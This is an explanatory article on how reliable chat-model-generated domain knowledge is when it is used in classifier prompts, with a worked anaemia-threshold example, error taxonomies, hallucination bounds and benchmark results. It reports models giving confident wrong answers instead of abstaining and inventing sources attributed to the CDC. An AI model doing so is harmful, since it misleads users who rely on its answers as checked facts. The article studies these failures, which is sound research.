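# Reliability of domain knowledge generated by ChatGPT and used in classification prompts

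## How knowledge from a chat model gets into a classifier's prompt

Classification means giving each item one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, benign or malignant, or forty product categories. The older way to automate it is to train a program on many examples that people have labelled. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives, can classify items with few labelled examples or none. The user writes a prompt (the text the model receives) containing the item and the list of labels, and the model replies with a label.

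In specialised fields, the right label for an item often depends on facts that the item does not contain, such as a diagnostic threshold or the slang of a trade. A common remedy is to ask a chat model, often OpenAI's ChatGPT, for those facts and paste its answer into the prompt. The pasted text is *elicited knowledge*. The model that writes it is the *generator*, and the model that reads the item and assigns a label is the *classifier*. One model can do both jobs. This procedure saves work because nobody has to look anything up, but it also means that a false answer can enter the prompt as easily as a true one.

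### The two steps, in an invented example

Suppose a hospital wants to sort the records of adult women by whether the patient has anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Someone first asks a chat model which haemoglobin level defines anaemia in women and gets the answer "below 13 grams per decilitre (g/dL)". The hospital then puts that answer at the top of the classifier's prompt, adds one patient's record, and asks for "anaemia" or "no anaemia". It does the same for each remaining record.

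The hospital and the chat model's answer are invented, but the thresholds come from the World Health Organization. WHO's *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations* (2024) defines anaemia as haemoglobin below 120 grams per litre (12 g/dL) for non-pregnant women aged 15 to 65 and below 130 (13 g/dL) for men of the same age. The chat model has given the men's value for women. A woman with 12.4 g/dL does not have anaemia by WHO's definition, but a classifier that follows its prompt will label her anaemic, along with every other woman from 12 up to 13 g/dL.

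The mistake is easy to overlook because 13 g/dL is a real threshold. The correct figure also holds only for some women. WHO sets lower cutoffs in pregnancy (11 g/dL in the first and third trimesters, 10.5 in the second) and raises the cutoff for smokers and for people who live at altitude. At 1,800 metres the adjustment is 1.1 g/dL, which brings the women's cutoff to 13.1, close to the chat model's wrong answer. The numbers below are for non-pregnant, non-smoking women who live near sea level.

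### The formula

*Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3, a forerunner of the ChatGPT models, to generate statements for a classifier to use in answering multiple-choice questions about everyday facts and school science. GPT-3's prompt contained an instruction, five handwritten pairs of a question and a helpful statement, and then the new question. For the question of how many wings penguins have, the handwritten statement was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." The researchers avoided statements that gave the answer away, such as "Penguins have two wings", because they wanted GPT-3 to supply premises from which the classifier could work out the answer.

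Write q for the question. The generator produces M statements:

k_m ∼ p_G(k | q), for m = 1, …, M

Here p_G(k | q) is the probability that the generator G writes the statement k after reading q, and the sign ∼ means that each statement is a random draw from those probabilities. Liu and colleagues set M to 20 on most tasks and threw away repetitions and empty answers. Next they put each statement in front of the question, which gives the versions q_1 to q_M, and kept the bare question as q_0. The classifier I reads every version separately and gives each possible answer a a probability, p_I(a | q_m). The final answer is the one with the highest probability anywhere:

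â = argmax over a of [ max over m = 0, …, M of p_I(a | q_m) ]

One test item reads "the word children means [blank] or more kids". Given only this item, the classifier assigned a probability of 0.37 to "one" and 0.35 to "two", the correct answer. Adding the generated statement "The word child means one kid" before the item raised the probability of "two" to 0.91, which changed the classifier's answer from "one" to "two".

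The formula doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so a false statement that leaves the classifier 99% sure is chosen over a true one that leaves it 90% sure. The question with no statement added is one of up to 21 versions compared, and its answer is used only when no statement makes the classifier more confident. Even so, the rule did better than the two alternatives that Liu and colleagues tried on QASC, a set of school science questions. Taking the single highest probability gave 58.3% correct answers, compared with 56.3% for adding the probabilities across versions and 55.9% for multiplying them.

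The procedure raised scores on most of the tests. With an off-the-shelf T5 classifier, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 72.5% on questions about numbers of things and from 44.9% to 55.0% on QASC. On the task closest to ordinary classification, judging whether a statement is true or false, a classifier already trained for the task improved from 70.2% to 73.0%. GPT-3 gained 9 points on the number questions from statements it had generated itself, so one model can be both generator and classifier. But the generator has to be fairly large, since versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer gave no significant gain in that role.

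These figures come from common-sense questions and 2021 models, so they are a poor guide to how much a current classifier gains from elicited knowledge on a topic like blood tests. The formula also applies to classification, with labels in place of answers. The hospital in the example uses the formula's simplest case, with one statement and no comparison against the question alone, so no other prompt can override the statement if it is false.

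### Where else the knowledge could come from

The main alternative is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and pastes the passages it finds into the prompt. These passages can also be wrong or irrelevant, but they existed before the query, and a reader can trace each one to its source. A chat model that answers from its training alone draws on what researchers call *parametric knowledge*, and the reader has no source document to check.

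Neither retrieved nor generated knowledge works better on every task. On the number questions, Liu and colleagues found that sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and a database of general facts added 0.2 points on the core test set, while generated statements added 9. On the true-or-false task, Google snippets and generated statements gave nearly equal results, 73.3% and 73.0%. On QASC, the retrieved text consisted of the same facts used to write the questions, and the score was 76.9% with that text and 58.3% with generated statements. Generated knowledge was most valuable where no suitable collection existed to search, which is also where a user has the least to check it against.

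Experts can also write the domain knowledge, so that someone with relevant training is responsible for its content. Another source is data. In *ChatGPT-HealthPrompt*, Nazary, Deldjoo and Di Noia (2023) trained conventional statistical models on heart patients' records and turned the results into sentences about which measurements matter most. Their prompt for the classifier, GPT-3.5 Turbo, begins with the task (answer 1 if a patient's blood vessels have narrowed by more than half, 0 if by less) and explains thirteen attributes, such as age, type of chest pain and cholesterol. A few solved examples follow, then the domain knowledge, and finally the new patient's values.

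The printed version of that prompt also contains an instruction to evaluate credit risk and answer 1 if it is good, apparently left over from another task. It appears directly under the instruction to answer 1 for a high risk of heart disease. Prompts are ordinary text, so no software detects this kind of mistake.

### One text for every item, or one for each

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the generator wrote new statements for each question, which is called *item-level knowledge*. Someone with a fixed list of labels can instead ask once per label for a definition, a threshold or a list of typical features, and reuse the answer for every item. This is *class-level knowledge*, and the hospital's 13 g/dL is an example.

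Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Potential of Knowledge-Prompted ChatGPT for Enhancing Drug Trafficking Detection*, used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to find Instagram posts that advertise illegal drugs. They first showed it up to 40 labelled posts and had it describe what drug sellers' posts have in common. The description included coded language, unusual messaging platforms, discreet contact with the seller, missing prescriptions and promises of fast delivery. They then placed this same description before every post that the model had to classify. The description drew on labelled examples as well as the model's own knowledge, which probably made it better than one generated without examples.

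Errors spread differently depending on whether each record gets its own note or all records share one definition. If a generator gets 5% of its texts wrong and there are 1,000 records to classify, about 50 records will get a false note when each has its own. A shared definition has a 5% chance of being false, in which case it affects all 1,000 records. The expected number of affected records is 50 either way, but a false shared definition pushes the errors in the same direction. The hospital's false threshold, for example, makes anaemia look more common among women than it is. Errors in separate notes might partly cancel out.

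This comparison assumes that errors in item notes are independent, but they may well not be. A generator that gives 13 g/dL when asked for a definition may repeat that figure in many notes. Class-level text is easier to check, because a doctor can read one definition in a minute but would not have time to read 1,000 notes.

### Counting what the knowledge changes

Researchers can measure the effect of elicited knowledge by having the classifier label every item twice, once without the knowledge and once with it. A *harmful flip* is an item that the classifier labels correctly without the knowledge but incorrectly with it, and a *helpful flip* is the reverse. Liu and colleagues used the words "misleads" and "rectifies" for these flips, and had people rate the statements behind a sample of them.

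Accuracy is the share of items with the correct label. Items that are right both times, or wrong both times, add nothing to the difference between the two runs, so

change in accuracy = (helpful flips − harmful flips) / number of items

The hospital example shows why the two counts matter separately. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women have anaemia. Without a threshold in the prompt, the classifier misses 60 of them and wrongly flags 40 healthy women, all with haemoglobin between 12 and 13 g/dL. With the false threshold, it flags every woman below 13 g/dL.

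| Haemoglobin | Women | Correct without the threshold | Correct with it | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 (anaemia) | 200 | 140 | 200 | 60 helpful |
| 12 to just under 13 (no anaemia) | 150 | 110 | 0 | 110 harmful |
| 13 and above (no anaemia) | 650 | 650 | 650 | none |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 850 | |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, which matches (60 − 110) / 1,000. The false threshold did catch all 60 anaemic women the classifier had missed. If the classifier had instead missed 120 of the 200, the same threshold would have produced 120 helpful flips and 110 harmful ones, and accuracy would have risen from 84% to 85%. A user who looked only at accuracy would then have kept the threshold, even though every woman between 12 and 13 would still have had the wrong label.

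Accuracy can also hide failure on a rare class. If 2 patients in 100 have anaemia, a classifier that always answers "no anaemia" is 98% accurate. Researchers therefore often report macro F1 as well. For each class, precision is the share of items given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of items in the class that are given the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The classifier that always answers "no anaemia" has a macro F1 of about 0.49. In the table above, macro F1 drops from 0.84 to 0.81. The flip equation does not apply to macro F1 because the effect of a single flip depends on the class it falls in.

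In Hu and colleagues' study, the classifier was right on 87.8% of posts without added knowledge, 89.8% with ChatGPT's description, 90.7% with a text written by experts, and 91.9% with both. The 2-point gain from ChatGPT's description is a net figure. It could come from 3 helpful flips (wrong answers corrected) and 1 harmful flip (a right answer made wrong) per hundred posts, or from 12 and 10. Checking whether a net gain of this size exceeds chance requires a significance test. With the description, precision on drug-selling posts rose from 90.2% to 95.4% but recall fell from 87.2% to 85.6%, so among the posts that really did sell drugs, it caused more harmful flips than helpful ones.

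Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a few posts. The classifier at first mistook a pain clinic's advertisement about avoiding reliance on pills for drug dealing, but got it right when given ChatGPT's description. Another post listed drugs with full stops between the letters to evade filters. The classifier recognised it unaided but judged it innocent after reading ChatGPT's description, which did not mention the trick. With the experts' text, which did mention it, the classifier got the post right. But the experts' text also changed correct answers to wrong ones on two other posts, so even carefully written text can mislead the classifier. The researchers chose these posts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often each outcome occurs.

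### Which model "ChatGPT" is

In both of these 2023 experiments, "ChatGPT" meant GPT-3.5 Turbo. ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI has changed its underlying model many times since the launch in November 2022. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default on 7 August 2025, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed before the end of that year. NDTV reported that GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May 2026, and that the older model stayed available to paying subscribers for three more months.

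Such a change can considerably alter how reliable the elicited knowledge is. Neowin reports that, by OpenAI's own measurement, the successor to GPT-5.3 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims (fluent statements that are false or unsupported) about medical, legal and financial matters. An error rate measured in April could therefore have been double the true rate by June, even for someone who kept using the same website. Programmers who request the model by the name "chat-latest" face the same problem, because OpenAI pointed that name at the new default.

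Even a model's name can refer to more than one version. In August 2026 OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol only for the Chat part of ChatGPT, while Work and Codex, the parts for longer office tasks and for programming, kept a different version under the same name. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the Chat tab ran GPT-6 Sol for paying customers from 7 October, with GPT-6 Astra used for the "Pro" reasoning option. Users of the free plan and the cheaper Go plan began to get GPT-6 Luna a day later.

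In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the newest generation, two models for Work, Codex and the API. On 24 November, OpenAI added a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation to ChatGPT's Chat tab (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*; Europa Press, 2026, *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas*).

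In early December 2026, two people who ask "ChatGPT" for a haemoglobin threshold at the same time may be using different models, depending on their plan, the tab they have open and the reasoning option they chose. Researchers who report results for ChatGPT need to give the exact model, the date and how they accessed it. A hospital that pastes the answer into a prompt would benefit from keeping the same record.

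## What kinds of errors generated domain knowledge contains, and how often

The hospital's generator gave a real threshold for the wrong group of people. Generated knowledge can also contain other kinds of errors, and the kind of error determines which items the classifier mislabels and how easily a reader can spot the problem. Some of the errors below are real and others are invented for illustration, and all the classification tasks are invented.

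### Six kinds of error

The best-known error is hallucination, where a model makes up a rule, figure or reference. For *In ChatGPT We Trust* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the victim in an American domestic violence case can drop the charges. ChatGPT wrongly answered yes, when the decision belongs to the prosecutor. If a legal-aid office pasted that answer into a prompt for sorting case files into "open" and "closed", the classifier would mark a file as closed whenever the victim had asked to drop the charges, even if the prosecution was continuing.

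Invented sources make a false rule look checked. When Shen and colleagues told ChatGPT to act as an expert, it answered a question about obesity in US states with made-up figures and attributed them to the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency. Professionals also mistake such references for real ones. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a public list of American cases in which court papers cited sources invented by AI grew from about 200 entries to 1,598 in the year to June 2026.

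Wrong numbers are harder to notice than wrong rules, since few readers can tell by looking. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from energy. Coal coke, a fuel made from coal, has a heating value of 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, and the wrong answer in the example is 28.0 million. A steelmaker might use a classifier to flag deliveries of coke with a below-normal heating value. With 28.0 in the prompt, the classifier would wrongly flag every delivery from 24.8 up to 28.0.

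Guidance can also be correct when written and wrong a few years later. *MedREQAL* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024) tested whether models can recall the conclusions of systematic reviews, which weigh all the good evidence on a medical question. One review from 2016 found too little evidence to reach a verdict on a treatment, but its 2023 update had enough new studies to reach a positive one. A classifier that checks health claims using the 2016 conclusion would label true claims about that treatment "not enough evidence".

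An *out-of-scope statement* is true of a different group, time, place or entity. The legal age for buying alcohol is 21 in the United States and 18 in Britain. If a generator gives the American age and a British supermarket uses it to sort sales records, the classifier will flag lawful sales to customers aged 18 to 20.

Other errors are omissions. The summary "anaemia in women means haemoglobin below 12 g/dL" omits WHO's altitude adjustment. A clinic at 1,800 metres that uses it will miss anaemic women with haemoglobin from 12 up to 13.1 g/dL. Women with haemoglobin of 9 or 15 g/dL get the right label either way, so the omission causes errors for borderline patients, the group for whom domain knowledge would help the classifier most.

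The last kind of error is treating typical features of a class as its definition. If the prompt defines anaemia by its common signs, tiredness and pallor, the classifier will wrongly include tired patients with normal blood and miss anaemic patients who feel well.

Someone who checked each sentence against a reference book would catch the false rule about dropping charges and the wrong heating value. They would accept the American drinking age, the haemoglobin threshold without its altitude adjustment, and the remark that anaemic people are often tired, because all three are true. Text can therefore score high on factuality and still produce wrong labels.

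### Why specialised fields are worse

A model is more likely to get a fact wrong if the fact is rare in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, give a mathematical account of this. They start from a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. The test for this task consists half of true statements from the training text and half of random false ones. A language model can take the test if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The result links the two abilities:

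err ≥ 2 · err_valid − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, err_valid is its error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. It is usually small after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

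The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Each false statement has a weight of 1/(2|E|), but the model generates each one it wrongly accepts with probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice that weight. So a model that can't tell true statements from false ones must also produce false ones.

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound from the *singleton rate* sr, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

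err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion examples, 364 wrong dates for each birthday and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms are about 0.005 each, so a model with δ = 0 gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong. The model is prone to errors on birthdays that appear only in one obituary, but not on Einstein's, which appears in many places.

The bound applies only to models that have just been pretrained, so it does not predict ChatGPT's error rate. It is also uninformative for yes-or-no facts, because with only one wrong answer the term 2/|E| is already 2. But many specialised facts, like birthdays, have many plausible wrong values and are rarely mentioned. WHO's 12 g/dL threshold probably appears in thousands of texts, and the adjustment for an altitude of 1,800 metres in far fewer.

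Changes in guidance are another source of errors. A threshold that was standard for fifteen years appears many times in the training text, but its replacement may appear only a few times. The wording of an old textbook doesn't show that it is out of date.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On those benchmarks, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

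Their remedy is to state a confidence level t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should not answer unless it is more than 90% sure. But developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters tend to prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

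Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues object that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible because the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". The distinction matters for elicited knowledge because a user who gets a confident wrong number has no reason to look the threshold up, as they could if the model had answered "I don't know".

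### Error rates on short questions

The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures what a model can recall and whether it admits ignorance. Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis published it in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without search or other tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

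A second model grades each answer. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining answers, the main score is

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and the rest count as zero. This is Kalai and colleagues' penalty with t = 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50%. That level of confidence is low when the answer is a threshold that someone will apply to a thousand patients.

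The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong (0.81 × 61%).

Someone who pastes answers into a prompt needs to know what share of the answers given are wrong, i / (c + i), where i is the number of incorrect answers and c the number of correct ones. The published scores are enough to estimate this share. The 2026 figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of early November.

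| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1, 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives a wrong answer much less often than Claude 4.1 Opus did, yet its hallucination rate is higher because it rarely abstains when it lacks the answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 and leaves more than a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. Carbon's behaviour is safer for elicited knowledge because a user can see a gap and fill it. Carbon had the highest index on the current set, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46.

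The two question sets are not directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the original set, Artificial Analysis recorded a rise in the best index from 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus in November 2025 to 44 for GPT-6 Astra by about September 2026. A newer model can still guess more than an older one. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers on the original set than Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two effects cancelled out in the index.

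The best model also depended on the field. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. The wrong-answer rates probably overstate the risk for textbook facts, because Jackson and colleagues selected questions that only an expert could answer. But they may understate the risk for a request such as "describe the typical features of each class", because the study's instructions encouraged models to abstain and this request does not. A change of wording can also change the answer.

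Rates published elsewhere also need checking, because they can be revised and sources can disagree. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the hallucination rates in its announcement from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found the changes by comparing archived copies of the page. OpenAI described them as fixes to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Voss gives a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis listed 11% for Carbon and 4% for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon.

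Models have only fairly recently begun to decline questions often. In 2023, Shen and colleagues tested the March version of GPT-3.5 on 5,695 questions from ten existing test sets, and GPT-4 on a sample of 1,000. Some questions had no correct answer, such as who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". GPT-3.5 identified 27% of these as unanswerable and GPT-4 identified 14%. Law was among the weakest of the eight fields, 12 points below average on questions to be answered from a supplied passage. In a hand-checked sample of 100 questions, 6.8% of answers contained hallucinated facts.

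Early GPT-4 models also overstated medical evidence. Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo sort 2,786 medical questions by whether the evidence supported a treatment, refuted it or was insufficient. It chose "supported" 1,835 times, although the reviews supported the treatment in only 543 cases. GPT-3.5 had produced the reference labels, and about 8% of a checked sample were wrong, far too few to explain the difference. OpenAI has long since replaced these models. The tendency to guess seen in 2023 remains, but it is now strong in some models and weak in others.

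### When the guideline has changed

AA-Omniscience tests single facts, but revised guidance often changes several things at once. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 changes between older and newer versions of clinical guidelines. GPT-5 extracted the changes from the full texts and then checked them in a separate step. Of these, 541 add a recommendation, 116 alter a threshold, 104 widen the group of patients and 65 narrow it.

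The researchers designed three conditions. In the closed-book condition, a model receives only the clinical topic and has to give the current recommendation. In the prior-only condition, it also receives the old recommendation. In the full-evidence condition, it receives the old recommendation and passages from the new guideline, and has to write the updated version. Someone who asks a chat model for domain knowledge without attaching documents is using it closed-book. The main results, however, come from the full-evidence condition.

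GPT-5 graded each answer on whether it got the direction of the change right, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the change. Suppose a guideline lowers the blood pressure at which treatment should start from 140 to 130, but only for patients with diabetes. The answer "treatment now starts at 130" gets the direction right but omits the restriction to patients with diabetes. With this answer in its prompt, a classifier would label patients without diabetes "needs treatment" at 135.

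GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models tested, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9%. Its answers were clinically correct in 91.6% of cases, so about one in twelve was wrong even with the new guideline supplied. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that the researchers studied in more detail, recognised 90.8% of the changes and fully incorporated 58.5%, and 80.2% of its answers were clinically correct. Larger models in the same family did better overall, but the gap between recognising changes and fully incorporating them did not shrink significantly.

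When the prompt included the new guideline, Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, while 41.5% were incomplete or wrong in some way. Common errors included missing qualifiers, the wrong patient group and changes that were only partly carried over. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence cut outdated content to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness to 82.6%, but made no clear difference to how often answers fully incorporated the new guideline. Outdated content may well be more common when the prompt doesn't include the new guideline.

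Two doctors checked 300 of the answers and found an even wider gap, with 92.3% recognising the change and 52.0% incorporating it fully. The sample deliberately included extra cases of certain types, so these percentages don't describe the whole benchmark. The doctors judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect and the other 83 consistent with the new guideline despite omissions. Writing an updated recommendation is similar to writing class-level knowledge, but Zeng and colleagues did not give the answers to a classifier, so the study can't show how many labels the missing qualifiers would change.

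### From one answer to a whole paragraph

AA-Omniscience grades short answers such as a number or a name, and ChronoEvo grades one recommendation at a time. Elicited knowledge is usually a paragraph that combines a definition, a threshold or two, several typical features and perhaps an exception. If a paragraph makes ten claims, each has a 95% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, then the chance that all ten are correct is

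0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

With twenty claims, the chance that all are correct falls to 36%. For ten claims to have a 95% chance of all being correct, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

Errors in one paragraph are unlikely to be independent. A generator that confuses two diseases may get five claims wrong together, which makes a completely correct paragraph more likely than the formula suggests. If ten claims each have a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is between 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, and 95%, if they always do. Short-answer benchmarks can't show where in this range a given generator falls, but CONNER, a framework for evaluating model-generated knowledge, scores longer passages for factuality.

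Length also seems to cause omissions. In the tests of Qwen3-4B, Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of full incorporation fell by about half for each standard deviation increase in the length of the updated recommendation, after adjusting for the type of change and other differences.

A false claim also affects only the items that depend on it. A wrong remark about a rare symptom of anaemia may change no labels, unlike the hospital's wrong threshold.

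## Variation between answers, and checks that use only the model

Suppose ten people ask a chat model which haemoglobin level defines anaemia in women. Seven get 12 g/dL, which is correct, two get 13, and one gets 11. Each sees only one answer and has no reason to suspect that the others differ. Someone who asks ten times sees the answers vary, which is a useful warning because models' answers tend to vary more on facts they get wrong. Several hallucination checks use this pattern. They need no reference book or expert, but they miss any wrong answer that the model gives every time.

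### Why answers change

Some of the variation comes from chance. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program that runs it usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives "12" a probability of 0.7, "13" 0.2 and "11" 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable word. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate. If the correct threshold were 12 but the probabilities of "12" and "13" were swapped, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would make the program pick "13" 91% of the time instead of 70%.

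On short trivia questions, random sampling seldom changes whether a model's answer is right. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three open models each question six times, once with the most probable words and five times at temperature 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B answered 66.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard trivia set, correctly all six times, 30.6% incorrectly all six times, and only 3.4% with a mixture of right and wrong answers. The mixed share never exceeded 5.3% across all three models and a second set of questions. A higher temperature would probably raise it.

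Changing the prompt had a larger effect. The researchers took the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and added text before them, such as an instruction to be truthful or a request in the voice of a nervous student. Between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong. When told to be truthful and accurate, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The new prompts also contained one solved example instead of three, so the added text may not be the only cause.

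Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave older open models multiple-choice questions and shuffled the order of the options. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% regardless of the order, but its answer to about 60% of the questions changed at least once. Llama3-8B-Instruct was equally accurate, and its answer changed at least once on 31% of the questions. These percentages overstate the effect of a single reshuffle, because the share of questions with at least one change grows as more orders are tried.

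Prompt wording also affects how readily a model says it doesn't know. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, tested this with 1,080 questions, including 213 that no model could answer, such as who painted an invented mural. Their reliability score is the share of all questions on which the model answers correctly or, if the question is unanswerable, says it doesn't know. Every run used temperature 0, so the differences don't come from random sampling. Llama-3-8B scored 0.28 with a prompt that asked only for a short answer, 0.35 with the standard prompt, 0.41 with a prompt that put markers around each part, and 0.44 with a shortened version of the standard prompt.

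The lowest score can't be fairly compared with the other three, because its prompt told the model to guess if uncertain, while theirs let it abstain. Switching from the standard prompt to the shortened one raised Llama-3-8B's correct abstentions from 11% to 73% of the unanswerable questions, but lowered its accuracy on the answerable ones from 41.4% to 37.5%. It gained about 131 correct responses and lost about 34, so the improvement came entirely from guessing less. The effect depends on the model, since Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.38 with both prompts.

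A model can also accept a fact in one form and reject it in another. In *Reliable and Diverse Evaluation of LLM Medical Knowledge Mastery*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) built PretexEval, a test that restates each medical fact in eight ways. For example, if the fact is that drug A may treat disease B, the test reverses it ("the drugs prescribed for disease B include A"), applies it to a patient ("if a patient has disease B, drug A may cure them"), negates it ("drug A cannot treat disease B"), and combines these operations. The model judges whether each statement is true, so guessing scores 50%.

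On facts from MedLAMA, a biomedical database, GPT-4o judged 85.8% of plainly worded statements correctly and 81.7% of the PretexEval versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell much further, from 82.1% to 66.2%. On DiseK, a database of common diseases, GPT-4o fell from 81.3% to 76.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 73.5% to 60.3%.

Part of the drop on DiseK may come from a flaw in the test. One of its templates turns "Y is a common symptom of X" into "if a patient has symptoms of Y, they are very likely to have X" and counts both as true. Fever is a common symptom of malaria, for example, but a patient with a fever is not necessarily very likely to have malaria. A model that correctly rejects such a statement is marked wrong. The test also had the models judge existing statements, whereas generating domain knowledge requires writing new ones.

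A change of model version can alter answers even if the user changes nothing. OpenAI has repeatedly replaced the model behind ChatGPT, and repeating a question ten times in one afternoon doesn't show what the next model will answer. Models can also differ in how consistently they repeat a wrong answer. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) looked at 347 questions that two open models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, both got wrong in all three attempts. On 181 of them, LLaDA mostly repeated one wrong answer while Dream's wrong answers varied. The reverse happened on only 17.

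Those were two separate models, and successive versions of ChatGPT may be more alike. Meng and colleagues recorded the exact version of every open model they tested, so anyone can repeat their runs. A user of the ChatGPT website can at least ask the same question again after each model change.

### Telling a contradiction from a rewording

Two answers can look different and mean the same, which is harmless, or look nearly identical and contradict each other. Consider three answers:

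- "Anaemia in women means haemoglobin below 12 g/dL."
- "Anaemia in women means haemoglobin below 13 g/dL."
- "Haemoglobin under 120 grams per litre indicates anaemia in women."

The top two answers contradict each other but share seven of their nine different words, an overlap of 0.78. The last answer means the same as the top one but shares only four of fourteen words with it, an overlap of 0.29. A program that groups answers by shared words would put the wrong threshold with the right one and the harmless rewording in a separate group. Darshan and colleagues grouped answers by word overlap in their main analysis. This method works better for names, such as the composer of a film score, than for numbers in a standard sentence.

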